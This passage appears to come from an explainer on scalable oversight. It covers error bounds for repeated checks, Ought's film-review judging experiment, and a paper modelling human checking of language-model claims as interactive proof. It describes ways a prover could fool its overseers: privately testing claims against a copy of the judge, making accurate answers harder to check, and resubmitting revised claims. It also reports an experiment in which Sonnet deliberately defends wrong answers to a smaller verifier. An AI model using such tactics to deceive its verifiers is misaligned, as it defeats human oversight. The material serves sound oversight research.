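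The overseer can count the attempts and use the union bound to limit the total risk. If the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 0.001% per attempt, the total risk over 1,000 attempts is at most 1%. When random spot-checks are possible, meeting this limit takes little extra work. If a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the steps to be wrong, the overseer needs 225 checks per attempt, compared with 90 for a 1% risk per attempt. Rerunning a learned judge doesn't improve reliability comparably, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

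Counting attempts also fails if the prover can search in private. A prover with its own copy of a learned judge could test thousands of claims and submit only one that passes, and the overseer would see a single attempt. Random checks avoid this problem if the overseer draws them after the prover commits to its answers.

For high-stakes uses, *UK AISI's Alignment Team* suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the outcome. This limits the damage from one carefully placed failure, but it works less well if the outputs come from the same model and fail together.

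### Judges who see one step each

People may make mistakes when they check an argument, even if its steps are sound. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge then saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

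The experiment covered 49 claims and collected 2,722 judgements. The larger arguments had an average of 4.2 steps. With the best settings for combining the judgements, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, but the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice, they accepted half of the true claims, but only about 60% of the claims they accepted were true. Judges gave widely different estimates for the same step, so small changes in how Ought combined those estimates could reverse the verdict.

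Breaking up the argument also created shared errors. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits high-school students. The rest of the review made it clear that they were older, but no short quotation could show this. Every judge who saw just the quotations had the same misleading evidence, so adding judges would not have solved the problem. Ought proposed letting the opposing expert explain what was missing instead of only quoting the text.

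If judges accept an argument only when every step passes, they can accept one with a false step only by wrongly passing that step, however many true steps surround it. But each step added to a true argument gives the judges another chance to reject it by mistake.

### Accepting a claim after enough checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a person who sometimes makes mistakes has checked enough to accept a claim. The person questions a language model about one fixed claim. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, whatever the model answers. Let h be the lowest chance that the person executes the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

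b = 1 − h(1 − q)

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/b. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first. A false claim passes each check with probability at most b, and its evidence drops to zero if it fails, so on average the evidence never increases. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that, whatever the model does, the probability that the evidence for a false claim ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

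For a true claim, the model must also give an adequate answer, which it does with probability at least a in each round. If reaching the threshold takes n checks, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ah)^n. This bound falls with every extra check. When the rates differ between rounds, the bound is the product of each round's value of ah.

In one example, the person uses Freivalds' test to check the product of two 20 × 20 tables of numbers. A wrong product passes each correctly executed test at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a is 99% and h is about 99%. In their model, h falls slightly from one check to the next because each check puts a little more mental load on the person. The person's total effort is also fixed, so h is lower if a longer review leaves too little effort for each check. They want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least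 90% of true ones:

| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only five checks meet both targets. The person could instead multiply the tables directly, which would settle the question if done perfectly. Zhang and colleagues assume this works 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of false claims could pass. If they halve the assumed mental load, direct multiplication also meets both targets. Nobody has measured these rates in people.

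Some reviews can't meet both targets, no matter how many checks they include. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and one violation makes it unusable. If there is only one violation, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the person does each check correctly 90% of the time, reaching the threshold for δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is then 0.9^332, which is practically zero. Checking each requirement once would take less work, though the person could still make mistakes.

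Both guarantees require the limits q, h and a to hold after every possible course of the conversation, but they don't require the rounds to be independent. A reviewer's average success rate can't establish that the limits always hold, because a model might give accurate answers in a form that makes them harder to check. Each guarantee also covers only one review of a fixed claim. If a model can revise a rejected claim and start again, and each false claim independently has a 5% chance of being accepted, there is a 51% chance that at least one will be accepted in 14 reviews.

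Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer without any change to it:

| Prover and verifier | Test | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
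| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

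These verifiers chose their own questions and didn't use the evidence threshold, so the results don't test the theorems. They do show that a verifier can stop being useful on harder questions. Haiku accepted true answers far more often than false ones on GPQA Diamond, but not on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims, and so challenged only those it partly understood.

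In a further test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both figures come from one attempt per question. At 9% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 61% of the time.
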